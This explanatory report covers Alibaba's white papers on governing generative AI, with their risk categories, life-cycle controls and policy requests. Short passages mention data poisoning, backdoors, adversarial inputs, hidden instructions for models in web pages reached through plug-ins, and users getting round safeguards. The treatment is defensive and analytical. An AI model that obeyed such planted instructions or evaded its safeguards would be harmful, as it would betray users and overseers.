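# Alibaba's white papers on governing generative AI: risks, controls and policy proposals

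## The white papers, their authors and their setting

Alibaba Group is a Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company that also develops the Qwen family of AI models. Since 2022 it has published a series of reports on the risks of AI and what companies and governments should do about them. The central one, the *AIGC Governance and Practice White Paper* of December 2023, covers generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code. AIGC stands for "AI-generated content", the usual term in Chinese industry for both the technology and its output.

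A white paper of this kind is a non-binding document in which a large developer describes the dangers it sees in its own products, what it does about them and what it would like from government.

### The 2023 white paper

Alibaba and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a standards body, released the paper on 27 December 2023 at a Beijing seminar on AI development and governance. The launch report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, 环球网's *阿里发布AIGC白皮书 AI发展要“防火墙+天花板”双管齐下* (2023), outlines the paper. The paper describes recent progress in generative AI and its uses around the world, gathers the doubts and worries people had raised about it, and compares how different countries were governing it. It then offers recommendations and practical measures from the standpoint of those who put the technology to use.

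环球网 also calls it the first specialist work in China to analyse the main risks of large models and generative AI systematically and to propose workable measures. ("Large model" is the Chinese shorthand for the big neural networks behind chatbots and image generators.) The claim depends on its narrow wording, because China already had a white paper on the technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper*, written before the launch of ChatGPT, dealt mainly with applications in online shopping, film and television, and news, so Alibaba could still present itself as first on risk.

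Searches under both of the 2023 paper's Chinese titles, AIGC治理与实践白皮书 and 生成式人工智能治理与实践白皮书, found no copy of the full text. Its argument has to be pieced together from the launch report, slides Alibaba presented in February 2024 at the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications), and later reports. The date, co-publisher and list of topics are well established, but the reliability of finer details depends on which document they come from.

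### Why publish with a standards body

CESI, an institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafts technical standards for electronics and software. It also houses the secretariat of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that wrote the detailed safety requirements for generative AI services.

Much of the practical detail of AI regulation in China is set out in such standards. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has translated the final version of the generative AI standard under the title *Cybersecurity Technology*. The standard includes procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. In its introduction, CSET says it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition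 in the Chinese industry and the rapid release of new models.

Fu Hongyu directs the AI governance centre at the Alibaba Research Institute (AliResearch), the company's in-house think tank. In July 2026 he told reporters that Chinese regulators draw clear compliance lines for companies and use strong standards bodies to absorb the industry's best practice quickly (蔡, 2026, *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇*). If that is how the system works, Alibaba has an obvious reason to write up its own practice with a standards body, since that practice may become part of what is later required of every company. The standards body gets engineering detail from a firm that runs these models at scale.

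This is an inference about motive. The closest the launch report comes to a stated reason is a remark by Xue Hui, who spoke for Alibaba at the seminar, that no single company, university or institution can develop and govern AI alone. But Alibaba did know the value of helping to draft standards. Its *Environmental, Social, and Governance Report 2022* (2022) describes the company's leading role in drafting a national vocational standard for "AI trainers", the workers who help to train and correct algorithms. The labour ministry issued that standard in November 2021.

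### AAIG and the ethics committee

AAIG, Alibaba's laboratory for AI governance and sustainable development (人工智能治理与可持续发展实验室), is the part of the company most closely associated with the white papers. It has also been called a research centre. Alibaba announced the laboratory, which then had 120 researchers, on 13 July 2021, according to Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory* (2021).

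They worked on the combined analysis of text, images and other signals, on adversarial learning (training a system against inputs designed to fool it), on causal networks, and on multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by acting in a shared environment. They also studied algorithms' fairness and interpretability (whether a person can work out why an algorithm made a decision). A month before the announcement, AAIG and Tsinghua University had released a benchmark platform for testing attacks on AI systems and defences against them.

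According to *阿裏(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, a notice from the Hong Kong broker uSMART, the laboratory ran a service called Green Net (綠網), which uses AI to detect risky content. More than 200 applications inside and outside Alibaba used it, and it had served over 10,000 business customers. Synced gives the same figure of 200 for the AI applications on which the laboratory worked, probably counting the same deployments. The laboratory's declared aims also reflected the concerns of online marketplaces. They were to build trust in the digital economy, punish conduct that harms merchants and users, and protect innovation.

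AAIG began with engineers who ran content filters, not with ethicists or a team studying the long-term dangers of advanced AI. Chinese regulators use the term "content security" for keeping illegal, false or otherwise prohibited material out of what a service produces, and Green Net was a tool for a closely related task. A marketplace checks what its users upload, but the operator of a generative AI chatbot must also check what its own model writes.

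Neither Synced nor uSMART names the department AAIG reported to. The kind of work AAIG did suggests a link to Alibaba's security department, as does Alibaba's choice of Xue Hui to speak at the 2023 launch. 环球网 introduces Xue as a researcher in that department and a member of the company's technology ethics committee.

Alibaba set up that committee in 2022 under Cheng Li, then the group's chief technology officer. In a company interview that Alibaba Cloud republished, Cheng called it a "gatekeeper for tech innovation". Seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy joined it, alongside members of the company's research division (DAMO Academy), its legal and compliance teams, and others. Its job was to draw up and apply an ethical framework for AI, with rules and accountability mechanisms. It started from six principles, the first of which was that AI should be "human-centric".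 The other five were inclusive and honest conduct, safe and dependable systems, respect for users' privacy, accountability that earns trust, and open cooperation with others.

Based on these descriptions, the committee sets rules for the whole group, while AAIG built and studied the tools. The published accounts do not describe a reporting line between them.

Cheng's interview indicates what worried Alibaba just before ChatGPT appeared. The main example was the recommendation algorithm. A model that ranks products by clicks and by the share of visits that end in a purchase will favour shops that already sell well, and small merchants lose out. Deepfakes were only one question among several.

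The first white paper was equally broad. Alibaba announced it in its *Environmental, Social, and Governance Report 2022* as a joint publication with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institution that advises the government, planned for September 2022. 环球网 confirms that it came out that year. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Sustainable Development Practice* covered topics including data security and privacy, consumer rights and fairness, the safety of autonomous driving, and "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for the technology behind deepfakes. Generated content was thus one topic among several. A year later it had its own white paper, which Alibaba produced with CESI instead of CAICT.

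### Who wrote the 2023 paper

The launch report credits Alibaba Group and CESI and does not mention AAIG. The evidence linking the laboratory to the text is circumstantial. The strongest evidence is the Chinese title of the 2022 white paper, 人工智能治理与可持续发展实践白皮书, which is AAIG's own name with "laboratory" replaced by "practice white paper". 环球网 treats the 2023 paper as the second in that series. Since the subject was also AAIG's daily work and Xue Hui had a post in the security department, some AAIG involvement looks likely.

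Fu Hongyu may also have helped write the 2022 and 2023 white papers. A biography published by the University of Hong Kong describes Fu as head researcher of the ethics committee and a director at AliResearch. It lists *Sustainable Development and Governance of AI* and *Generative AI Development and Governance* among the reports Fu wrote. These could well be loose translations of the two white papers' titles, though neither is an exact match.

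The white paper is most likely a group product, with policy analysis from AliResearch, technical material from the security side and the ethics committee connecting the two. Its joint attribution to Alibaba Group and CESI is undisputed, but the launch report does not support calling it "AAIG's white paper".

### The series after 2023

Alibaba published a third report in December 2024, again with CESI. Liu (2024), in *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI*, gives its title as *Large Model Technology Development and Governance Practice Report* and notes that Alibaba had now published work on AI governance three years running. The subject had shifted again, from generated content to the models themselves and the measures around them. By then, more than 300,000 businesses had used Alibaba's Qwen models. Qian Lei, a vice-president of the group, presented the company's safety measures at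 the accompanying seminar. Liu cites Yuan Yuan, the director of AliResearch, on the thinking behind the governance approach, which is another sign of the think tank's part in the series.

Alibaba issued its next publication, the *AI for Good Action Report*, on 3 November 2025. 环球网's *阿里巴巴发布AI向善行动报告 AI向善是技术走向成熟的试炼场* (2025) describes it as the first of its type from a Chinese technology company. The coverage is mostly about beneficial uses, such as cancer screening from ordinary CT scans and low-cost AI glasses for blind people. The ethics committee's principles reappear with changes. "Human-centric" is now the heading for the whole framework, and the list now includes a commitment to green, low-carbon development. The coverage names the research institute of the newspaper Southern Weekly as the outside participant and does not mention CESI.

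There is also a 2026 edition, listed on Alibaba's *Ratings & Awards* page alongside the company's annual environmental, social and governance reports. The page lists no fourth governance white paper, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the 2022, 2023 and 2024 reports are missing too. The two publications that Alibaba now presents under the heading of responsible AI are reports about using the technology for good. The company's account of what can go wrong is in the earlier series.

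By November 2025, the ethics committee's chair was Wu Zeming, Alibaba's chief technology officer. According to 环球网, several business units had set up their own arrangements for technology ethics by the end of March 2025, including the Taobao and Tmall shopping business, the Tongyi laboratory that builds the Qwen models, and the workplace app DingTalk. Alibaba's *Responsible tech for a sustainable future* page lists technology ethics as one of three working groups under the company's Sustainability Steering Committee, alongside groups for supply chains and diversity. 蔡 reports that Fu Hongyu still led the ethics committee's research group in July 2026.

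AAIG, by contrast, is absent from the coverage of the 2024 and 2025 reports. Alibaba has also reorganized its AI work repeatedly. In *阿里反思《置身钉内》了*, 黄 counts three major changes in 2026: a new business group in March, a group-wide technology committee in April, and in June the merger of the Qwen developers with another laboratory into a division called Token Foundry, directly under the chief executive. 黄 does not say where safety or governance staff ended up. AAIG may have closed, merged into another unit or carried on without publicity. Its absence from the later coverage is weak evidence of any change, because the 2023 launch report did not mention it either.

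### Similar titles from elsewhere in Alibaba

Other parts of the company also publish on governance, under titles that are easy to confuse with those of the series that began in 2022, but their papers are not part of it. AliResearch issues policy studies, and the HKU biography credits Fu with one called *AI Security as A Global Public Good*. Alibaba Group and Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance jointly wrote *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a consultation draft on global governance and China's approach to it. Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm, has a security white paper for Bailian (Model Studio in English), its platform for customers who build applications on AI models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites that white paper as an example of corporate practice.

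### How developers train a generative model

The risk analysis in the white papers follows a model from its development to its use, so readers need to know three terms. In *training*, a program processes a very large body of text, images or other data and adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that data well. For a language model, this mostly means predicting the next piece of a text. In *fine-tuning*, developers continue training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that the model learns to behave in a particular way. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, a person or an automatic grader scores them, and software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

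Different people's choices enter at each step. The original data contain whatever their authors wrote, true or false, private or public. The fine-tuning examples depend on the staff who select or write them, and the scores depend on what the graders reward. A filter such as Green Net acts on the finished output and can block a bad answer without changing the model.

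## Four kinds of risk and where they arise

*Exploration & Practice on Generative AI Governance* (Deng, 2024), the ITU slides Juan Deng presented for Alibaba in February 2024, divides the risks of generative AI into four categories and charts the stage at which each one enters. Whether filtering the finished output is enough depends on both the kind of fault and how it got in.

The white paper's scheme was probably much the same as Deng's. In *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, the consultation draft from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, Gu Dengchen, Liu Ming and two Tsinghua co-authors quote the white paper's call for a framework that classifies and governs risks over the whole life cycle. They then list the same four categories and four stages as Deng, but credit them to the industry in general. The exact definitions here are Deng's, and the white paper's may differ in detail.

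### The four categories

The personal information category covers data about people in the training data, in users' prompts and in the model's outputs. Deng names two problems, unauthorised use and transfer across borders. If a patient in Hangzhou pastes a medical record into a chatbot that runs on servers abroad, the record has left the country even if nobody misuses it.

Security of generated content concerns only the output, regardless of how it was produced. Deng includes illegal content (such as pornographic, discriminatory and racist material), false content, and content that violates ethics or morals. This category is very wide, and wider in China than elsewhere. Chinese rules also forbid online content that endangers national security or opposes the constitution's basic principles, as the law firm Zhong Lun (2024) explains in its advice on ChatGPT.

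Deng groups two kinds of problems under security of the model. Some are familiar from ordinary software: backdoors (hidden ways into a system), data theft and reverse engineering. Others are particular to machine learning, such as data poisoning, where somebody plants bad examples in the training data, and adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to fool the model. Deng also includes unfairness and inexplicability (a lack of interpretability), which can arise without anyone intending them, whereas the other problems involve an attacker. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for companies and public authorities, separates attacks from other risks by sorting 28 risks by origin: nine from proper use, seven from misuse and twelve from attacks.

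Intellectual property also has two parts, infringement in the training data and the "copyrightability" of what the model produces. The second is an odd risk to list. Whether anyone can own an AI-generated picture is an open legal question, so a customer who builds a product on one may be unable to stop a rival from copying it. Including this risk suggests that Alibaba drew up the list with business customers in mind.

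Wang, Yang and Zhou, like Alibaba, divide the risks into four classes in *中国AI治理的独立思考*, a white paper from a Chinese law firm and a compliance institute. Their classes include intellectual property, algorithms, and data security with personal information. They put discrimination and opacity under algorithms, much as Deng puts them under the model.

### Where each risk enters

Deng divides the life cycle into four stages: model training, service launch, content generation and content dissemination. In training, risk comes from the data and the model. At launch, it comes from the model and its plug-ins, the outside tools it can use. During generation, it comes from the user and the model. During dissemination, it comes from the spread of illegal or harmful material.

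Deng's two more detailed charts, one for language models and one for image models, split training into three steps and add a generation step. The table combines the two charts. Its "training data" column covers two steps from each chart (pre-training and fine-tuning for language models) because the entries for those steps are the same.

| Category | Training data, both kinds of model | Language: reinforcement learning | Language: generation | Image: personalisation | Image: generation |
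|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Unauthorised personal data | Reward encourages output of personal data | Users coax it out | Privacy problems grow | Output may contain biometric features |
| Generated content | Illegal and harmful material | Reward amplifies the fault | Users coax it out | Content problems grow | Output may be illegal or harmful |
| Model security | Biases | Reward amplifies the fault | Users exploit it through leading dialogue | Malicious use grows more likely | Output may be adversarial |
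| Intellectual property | Unauthorised works | Reward amplifies the fault | Users submit protected works | Imitation of particular styles grows | Output may carry an artist's style |

Half of the entries in each of Deng's charts are therefore about faulty data, but the two data steps differ in how the data can be checked. Staff can read through a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples, but a pre-training collection is too large for anyone to read in full, so developers have to rely on automatic filters.

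The reinforcement-learning entries need more explanation than Deng gives them. The automatic grader is usually a second model, the reward model, which developers train to predict how people would score an answer. Developers also penalize the model being trained for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Under this standard arrangement, the ideal result is that the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty.

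Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 5% of a model's answers to some question repeat a prejudice from the training data. The reward model scores those answers one point higher than the rest, perhaps because the graders it learned from liked a confident tone. If *β* is 0.5, the odds of a prejudiced answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its share of all answers goes from 5% to 28%. Deng's word "amplify" is right, because the reward multiplies prejudice that was already there. If the reward model instead scored the same answers one point lower than the rest, their share would fall to under 1%.

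Deng words the risk for personal information slightly differently, saying that a badly chosen reward may "encourage" the model to output it. This could plausibly happen if the reward favours complete and specific answers, because a model that has memorised somebody's telephone number would then score better by giving the number than by leaving it out.

The charts omit several risks in the list of categories. Backdoors, data theft, reverse engineering and cross-border transfer have no entry at any step, and the model-security row for language models covers only bias. Newer products have also added places where risks can arise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists four ways for personal data to leak: the training corpus, a document that the system retrieves to answer a question, the system's memory of earlier conversations, and its logs. Deng's charts cover the training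 corpus and, loosely, anything users can get the system to reveal.

### Why image models are different

The image chart has a column headed "model alignment" in place of reinforcement learning. All four entries in it are about personalisation, which means further training an image model on a small set of pictures of one person, object or style. For language models, alignment normally means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

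Deng lists the consequences of personalisation but not the mechanism, which is easy to infer. A general image model has seen few or no pictures of any given private individual, so it cannot draw that person on request. Personalising the model with twenty photographs from a social media account may enable it to do so. The same is true of a little-known illustrator whose work made up a tiny fraction of the original training data. Because personalisation concentrates the model on one person's face or one artist's style, it creates privacy and style imitation problems for people whose obscurity previously protected them.

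Customising a model makes malicious use easier because the person doing it chooses the training data. They can put back material the developer filtered out, and if the model runs on a private computer, no company filters its output. Alibaba releases models that people can use in this way. In *AIGC模型开源特别条款*, the terms for its free generative models, Alibaba Cloud says it screens training data and takes technical measures to make the models safe, but it declines to guarantee their safety, legality or accuracy and accepts no liability for what they produce.

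Safety tests of an original model don't establish that retrained copies are safe. In *多模态人工智能模型*, Jiang, Li and colleagues tested 22 mainstream models with unsafe prompts, including requests involving discrimination, copyright infringement and the misuse of people's likenesses. Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen 2.5.0 came second for safety in creating new images, behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, but that result would not carry over to a copy that someone had retrained on a classmate's photographs.

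The two charts probably differ more because of how people used the models in early 2024 than because of any fundamental difference between the models. People also fine-tune language models. A chatbot trained on one person's messages raises much the same privacy problem as an image model trained on that person's face, but Deng's language chart has no entry for it.

### Three invented cases

The following cases are made up, to see how well the categories hold.

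If a chatbot falsely tells a parent that a local schoolteacher was once convicted of fraud, Deng's list puts the claim under generated content, as false content, but it also concerns personal information because it is about an identifiable person. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of research on AI governance, would class the error as a fault of the model, because it groups hallucination (the invention of plausible falsehoods) with robustness and interpretability under "intrinsic security".

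The company's fix depends on how it classifies the false answer. If it treats the answer as bad content, it can block claims that link the teacher's name with fraud, but this protects only that teacher. If it treats the answer as a personal data problem, it will look for a record to correct, and there may not be one, because a model can generate a false sentence that appears nowhere in its training data. Only a change to the model, such as training it to answer "I don't know", would help other teachers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a wrong answer may instead come from a failure to retrieve the right document, which needs a different fix. Deng's language chart has no obvious place for a falsehood that a model generates despite sound data, a sensible reward and an honest question, although this is one of the most common complaints about chatbots.

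In the next case, someone trains an open image model on forty pictures by a living illustrator and sells the results. This is plainly an intellectual property risk, and Deng uses the personalisation of artistic styles as an example. But the category is little help in choosing a remedy, which also depends on the stage at which the problem arises. Copyright generally protects particular works and not a style, so the new pictures may not infringe it even if copying the forty originals for training did. Filtering the original training data would not have helped, because the seller added the illustrator's pictures later. The remedy has to apply to whoever customised the model, through a licence for the pictures or a claim against the seller.

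In a final example, an employer asks a chatbot to rank job applicants, and it places people from one province lower because its training data contained regional prejudice. This could fall under two categories in Deng's scheme, which lists discriminatory material under generated content but unfairness and biased data under model security. Zhong Lun treats bias inherited from training data as a content management issue. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety test based on a taxonomy of company policies and government rules, instead groups discrimination with privacy, fundamental rights and criminal activities.

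This case fits better under model security than under content. A content filter can catch a slur, but each ranking looks harmless by itself. The prejudice shows only when someone submits the same application many times with the province changed and compares the results. A company that treated the complaint as a content problem might never run that comparison. The remedy is to correct the data or the training.

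According to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024), Article 14 of the Interim Measures, China's binding rules for public generative AI services, combines content governance with model governance. Chinese law therefore does not make a company choose one category. Overlap between categories does less harm under a rule like this than it would inside a company where one team is responsible for the filter and another for the model.

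### What the scheme leaves out

Deng doesn't mention the loss of human control over AI, or the use of AI to help build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The nearest entries are the malicious use of customised models and the broad category of illegal content. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as illegal content, as would pornography, and the scheme doesn't distinguish between them by severity.

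The full white paper may have discussed dangers that the short slide deck left out, and 环球网's launch report does not list the paper's risks. Xue Hui said at the launch that AI calls for a forward-looking response because there is more we don't know about it than we do.

Alibaba had encountered these concerns by then. Its representatives attended the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, where China's vice-minister of science and technology called for AI to remain under human control, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A later issue described a December 2023 paper by CAICT, Alibaba's partner on the 2022 white paper, which named loss of control as a risk of large models. 环球网 reported that at Alibaba's launch seminar that month, Zhang Mi of Fudan University warned that a global race could lead developers to put safety aside for fear of falling behind.

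The narrow scope looks deliberate, and there is a reasonable case for it. When someone complains about a leaked telephone number or a copied picture, a company can find the stage where the fault arose and have a team fix it. Gu and colleagues argue that excessive optimism about a new technology leads regulators to treat possible risks as if they had already arrived, and so to regulate too much and too early. They also argue that only people who build and use the technology can see its risks directly. According to them, the most mature products in mid-2024 were chat and search tools for office work. It would have been hard to say at which stage of such a product human control might be lost.

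But their point about direct experience is also a reason not to wait. If developers are the first to see a danger, everyone else depends on them to look for it before there are complaints, and a scheme built around complaints gives developers little reason to look. During training, a model could learn how to help with a cyberattack long before any customer noticed. Gu and colleagues themselves look beyond existing services, discussing terrorists' misuse of AI and the catastrophic failures that might follow from connecting poorly understood models to robots and cars.

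They also expected AI agents that could operate every app on a phone to become a central issue within three to five years. Such an agent could empty its owner's bank account by mistake without leaking personal data, writing anything illegal or infringing copyright. Deng's scheme could only classify this loss under model security, where the language chart lists only bias.

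## Controls for developers and proposals for government

Deng assigns controls to the same four stages as the risks: training, launch, generation and dissemination. Spreading them out makes sense because staff know different things at each stage. Before training, they can inspect the data but can't tell what the model will learn from it. Once the model has answered a customer, they can read the answer and see whose account received it, but by then what the model has learned is hard to remove.

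Deng's slides describe each control in only a few words. The *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (2024), which Alibaba Cloud and CAICT prepared with about thirty other organisations, explains how engineers implement many of these controls. The report surveys techniques and is not part of the white paper series, so it may include methods that Alibaba doesn't use.

An invented example can show what the controls catch. A man with a grudge against a hospital asks a chatbot to write a notice falsely telling parents that the hospital has recalled a batch of vaccine. He wants it written in the name of a real children's doctor who works there, and he plans to post it in a parents' chat group.

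### Training

Deng's controls at this stage cover collecting, filtering, labelling and reviewing data, protecting personal information, and testing the model. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT advise developers to collect only openly available pages, keep a list of sources that carry illegal or harmful material, and record where and when they obtained each item. If a source later turns out to be bad, that record is the only practical way to find everything else that came from it.

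Filters range from keyword searches, which take little computing, to models that classify passages by meaning. Fu, Wang and colleagues, in *Large Language Model's Training Data White Paper*, describe how Alibaba filters personal information from its pre-training data. Software searches for keywords and fixed patterns of characters, then deletes or blurs what it finds. A pattern search easily finds a Chinese mobile number because it has eleven digits and starts with 1. A phrase like "the children's doctor who lives above the noodle shop" may also identify someone, but a pattern search would miss it. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT acknowledge that such searches miss some personal data and flag some harmless text. Fu and colleagues give no figure for how much Alibaba's method misses.

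For data labelling, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT recommend separate annotators, reviewers and arbitrators, with a test that annotators must pass before they start. Fu and colleagues argue that developers should keep some harmful examples and label them as unsafe instead of deleting them, because this helps a model recognise danger. This conflicts with simple filtering, since a model can't learn what a scam looks like if developers remove every scam from its data. Developers could combine the two approaches by filtering the huge pre-training collection strictly and adding a small, labelled set of bad examples during fine-tuning.

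The model tests include checks for robustness and fairness. A robustness test measures how often a model still answers correctly when a question contains misleading instructions or small distortions. A fairness test may count how often particular words appear in the model's answers about different groups of people. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT consider robustness testing fairly mature for language models but at an early stage for models that also handle images.

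Filtering the training data would not prevent the forged hospital notice, because the model learned to write such notices from genuine ones, which any sensible filter would keep. Fine-tuning could teach the model to refuse requests for forged official notices, but the hospital's own press office might make the same request in the same words during a real recall.

### Launch

Before launch, Deng calls for another evaluation of the model, an evaluation of its provider, security checks on plug-ins, a user agreement, and clear information for users. The second model evaluation is useful because customers receive a product with its own instructions and tools, which may behave differently from the trained model. Deng doesn't explain "model provider evaluation", but it presumably applies to a company that builds its service on another company's model and needs to know whether it can rely on that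 supplier.

Alibaba Cloud and CAICT recommend giving plug-ins only the functions and permissions they need. They also want developers to check any text that reaches the model through a plug-in, because a web page can contain hidden instructions meant for the model. The software should ask the user before taking risky actions, such as deleting email. Asking first could also stop an agent from emptying its owner's bank account by mistake.

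The man's request would probably pass here too. A test of medical accuracy might involve asking the model whether a vaccine is safe, which is a different task from drafting a notice to order. A search plug-in could even improve the forgery by finding the doctor's full title and the hospital's usual wording, all within its permissions. The user agreement may forbid impersonation, but that is unlikely to deter a man already set on deceiving parents. The agreement does give the company a clear ground for closing his account later.

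### Generation

Once the service is running, Deng's controls are content review, disposal of prohibited output, rules for collecting, storing, using and deleting personal information, and account management. In the review that Alibaba Cloud and CAICT describe, software first compares the user's request with a list of sensitive words that staff maintain, and a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) looks for harmful requests that the list misses. For some sensitive questions, the service returns an answer that staff wrote in advance or uses a model trained to answer them safely. Otherwise the main model answers, and the software checks its answer. If the answer fails the check, the service can end the conversation or rewrite the answer.

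Any word list that blocked the hospital notice would also block worried parents' questions about vaccines. A classifier might flag vaccine recalls as a sensitive subject, but it couldn't determine whether this recall was real. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT describe a technique that might help, in which software checks the model's draft answer against an outside source and corrects it. They propose it for the model's own mistakes. To catch the notice, a developer would have to extend it to falsehoods that the user asked for and connect it to an up-to-date list of recalls.

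Stricter filters block more harmless requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a thousand is harmful, and that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 950 harmful ones, miss 50, and block 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests would be harmless. Judging a filter therefore requires knowing both how much it misses and how much it wrongly blocks. Deng gives neither figure for Alibaba's filters.

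Account management works best against automated abuse. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT list techniques such as recognising a device that keeps returning under new names, limiting how fast an account can send requests, and spotting unusual logins. A man sending a single request from his own phone would trigger none of these, but his account links the notice to him, which is useful once he has posted it.

### Dissemination

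After publication, Deng relies on reporting, monitoring and tracing those who publish and spread harmful material. Labels can help with this. For text, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT suggest a statement at the beginning and end that AI wrote it, but anyone spreading the text can easily delete the statement. They list hidden watermarks only for images, video and audio.

Platforms can also try to detect AI-generated material without the author's cooperation. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* describes a service that checks whether an uploaded image was probably generated by AI, carries a hidden identifier, or contains AI-edited parts. Alibaba Cloud also offers detectors for text, but short official notices are hard to classify because those written by people are formulaic too. Detecting AI use also wouldn't show that a notice is false, since a hospital might use AI to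 write a true one.

The hospital probably discovers the forgery when a parent phones. It complains to the chat platform, which removes the post and identifies the account responsible. The chatbot's operator can then search its logs for the text. If the two services belong to different companies, neither company can trace the notice from request to post by itself. Controls at this stage limit the damage and help find the culprit, but they come too late to prevent the harm, because some parents may already have cancelled appointments.

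This search depends on storing information about algorithmic services, which is one of two requirements that Deng applies to the whole life cycle. Storage conflicts with the duty to delete personal information, because the log that identifies the forger also contains what thousands of other people asked about their health. Deng sets no retention period to balance the two. The other requirement is supply-chain management. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT recommend keeping an up-to-date inventory of the outside software components in a product and their versions, so that the developer can quickly find what a newly discovered flaw affects.

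### Safeguards inside and outside the model

At the seminar for the third white paper in December 2024, Qian Lei grouped Alibaba's measures differently, into two layers. Liu reports that the first is safety built into the model. Staff screen and label the data, add safety material during training, and check before launch that enough of the model's output passes on each type of risk. The second layer is external safeguards around the finished model, with daily checks that the results are still reliable and meet Alibaba's requirements.

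Much of this was already in Deng's slides. Adding safety material goes further than Deng's filtering because it gives the model examples of good behaviour as well as removing bad ones. The daily checks are also new. Deng schedules evaluations during training and at launch, but launch tests soon go out of date because users keep finding new ways around safeguards. However, Qian's two layers, as Liu describes them, don't include tracing harmful content after publication.

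A second layer helps most when it fails on different requests from the first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and an external filter misses 10% of harmful answers in tests. If the failures are unrelated, 0.5% of harmful requests succeed. But the requests that get past the model are often oddly worded. If the same wording also gets half of the answers past the filter, 2.5% succeed. With the hospital notice, both layers are likely to fail for the same reason, because neither has information about whether the recall happened.

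When people download a model, only the first layer comes with it, and retraining may weaken even that. Liu reports that developers had built more than 80,000 models on top of Alibaba's by the end of 2024.

Alibaba offers little evidence of how well either layer works. Liu gives no pass rates from the assessments and no results from the daily checks. The figures in 环球网's coverage of the 2023 launch are about medicine. In a sample of more than 20,000 people, Alibaba's AI found 31 lesions that doctors had missed, so the company was evidently able to measure and publish successful results. According to Alibaba's *Business integrity* page, Qwen models were among the first to gain an enhanced-level compliance certificate under a national scheme. The certificate is better evidence than the company's word alone, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards fail.

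### The argument for shared governance

The white paper's central proposal, which Gu and colleagues quote, is "agile" governance by many parties working together, alongside the life-cycle framework. Under agile governance, regulators revise their rules often as the technology changes.

The argument rests on Xue Hui's remarks at the launch that much about AI is still unknown and that no single institution can govern it alone. The hospital notice supports the second point. The chatbot's operator had the log and the chat platform had the post, but only the hospital could say the notice was false. A regulator could require all three to cooperate. But the argument establishes only that several parties must take part, not who decides when a company and a regulator disagree or who compensates the doctor.

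In November 2023, a month before the launch, CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had also called for agile governance and coordination among many parties in *大模型治理蓝皮报告*, arguing that regulators could no longer settle everything in advance. According to South China Morning Post's *Alibaba’s AI development could be stop-and-go*, Alibaba's outgoing chief executive called for a "cooperative effort from the whole society" to head off problems with AI.

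Alibaba's other main position is that development and safety should advance together. Xue described this as strengthening a firewall while breaking through a ceiling. The Interim Measures also give development and security equal weight, so this was a safe position for a Chinese company to take. Gu and colleagues argue for it more fully, saying that reducing hallucinations, combating deepfakes and preventing AI-assisted cyberattacks all depend on better technology, and that failing to develop is the greatest risk.

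The first part is right, but the conclusion is too strong. A more capable model may be better at spotting a forged notice, but it will also write a more convincing one. Whether progress makes people safer depends on which ability improves faster and who uses it. Gu and colleagues offer no evidence on either.

### What Alibaba's researchers ask of government

Neither 环球网's launch report nor the line that Gu and colleagues quote includes any specific requests the white paper may have made to government. Two related papers make more concrete requests, but they have different authors, so those requests can't be attributed to the white paper.

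Fu and colleagues wrote the training-data paper for Alibaba Group, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute in Fujian. They mainly ask regulators to relax restrictions on training data and focus on models' outputs, with remedies after harm occurs. They object to rules that require developers to record all the personal information in their training data, obtain consent for it, and find and delete material that may infringe copyright. A shortage of data, they argue, is holding Chinese models back. They also think nobody can define high-quality data in advance, because its value depends on the model's purpose and the results of training.

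The white papers propose that the law treat training on copyrighted works as fair use or grant a statutory licence for it. They argue that a model learns general patterns from a book and doesn't replace it, and they cite copyright exceptions in the European Union and Japan. They also call for more public data. Chinese courts put over 23 million documents online in 2020 but only 3 million in 2023, up to December. The papers also recommend that organisations share datasets for safety training, which would help Alibaba's competitors too.

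Controlling outputs is a poor substitute for some controls on inputs. An output filter doesn't address the objection a novelist may have to a company copying her book for training, even if the model never repeats a line of it. Alibaba also doesn't control the output of a downloaded model. Fu and colleagues' claim that removing personal information barely affects a model's performance also weakens the case for relaxing the rules on it. If they are right, a strict rule takes developers time and money to follow but hardly reduces what their models can do. The final national standard went against them on both personal information and copyright, with much more detail than an earlier draft, as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes.

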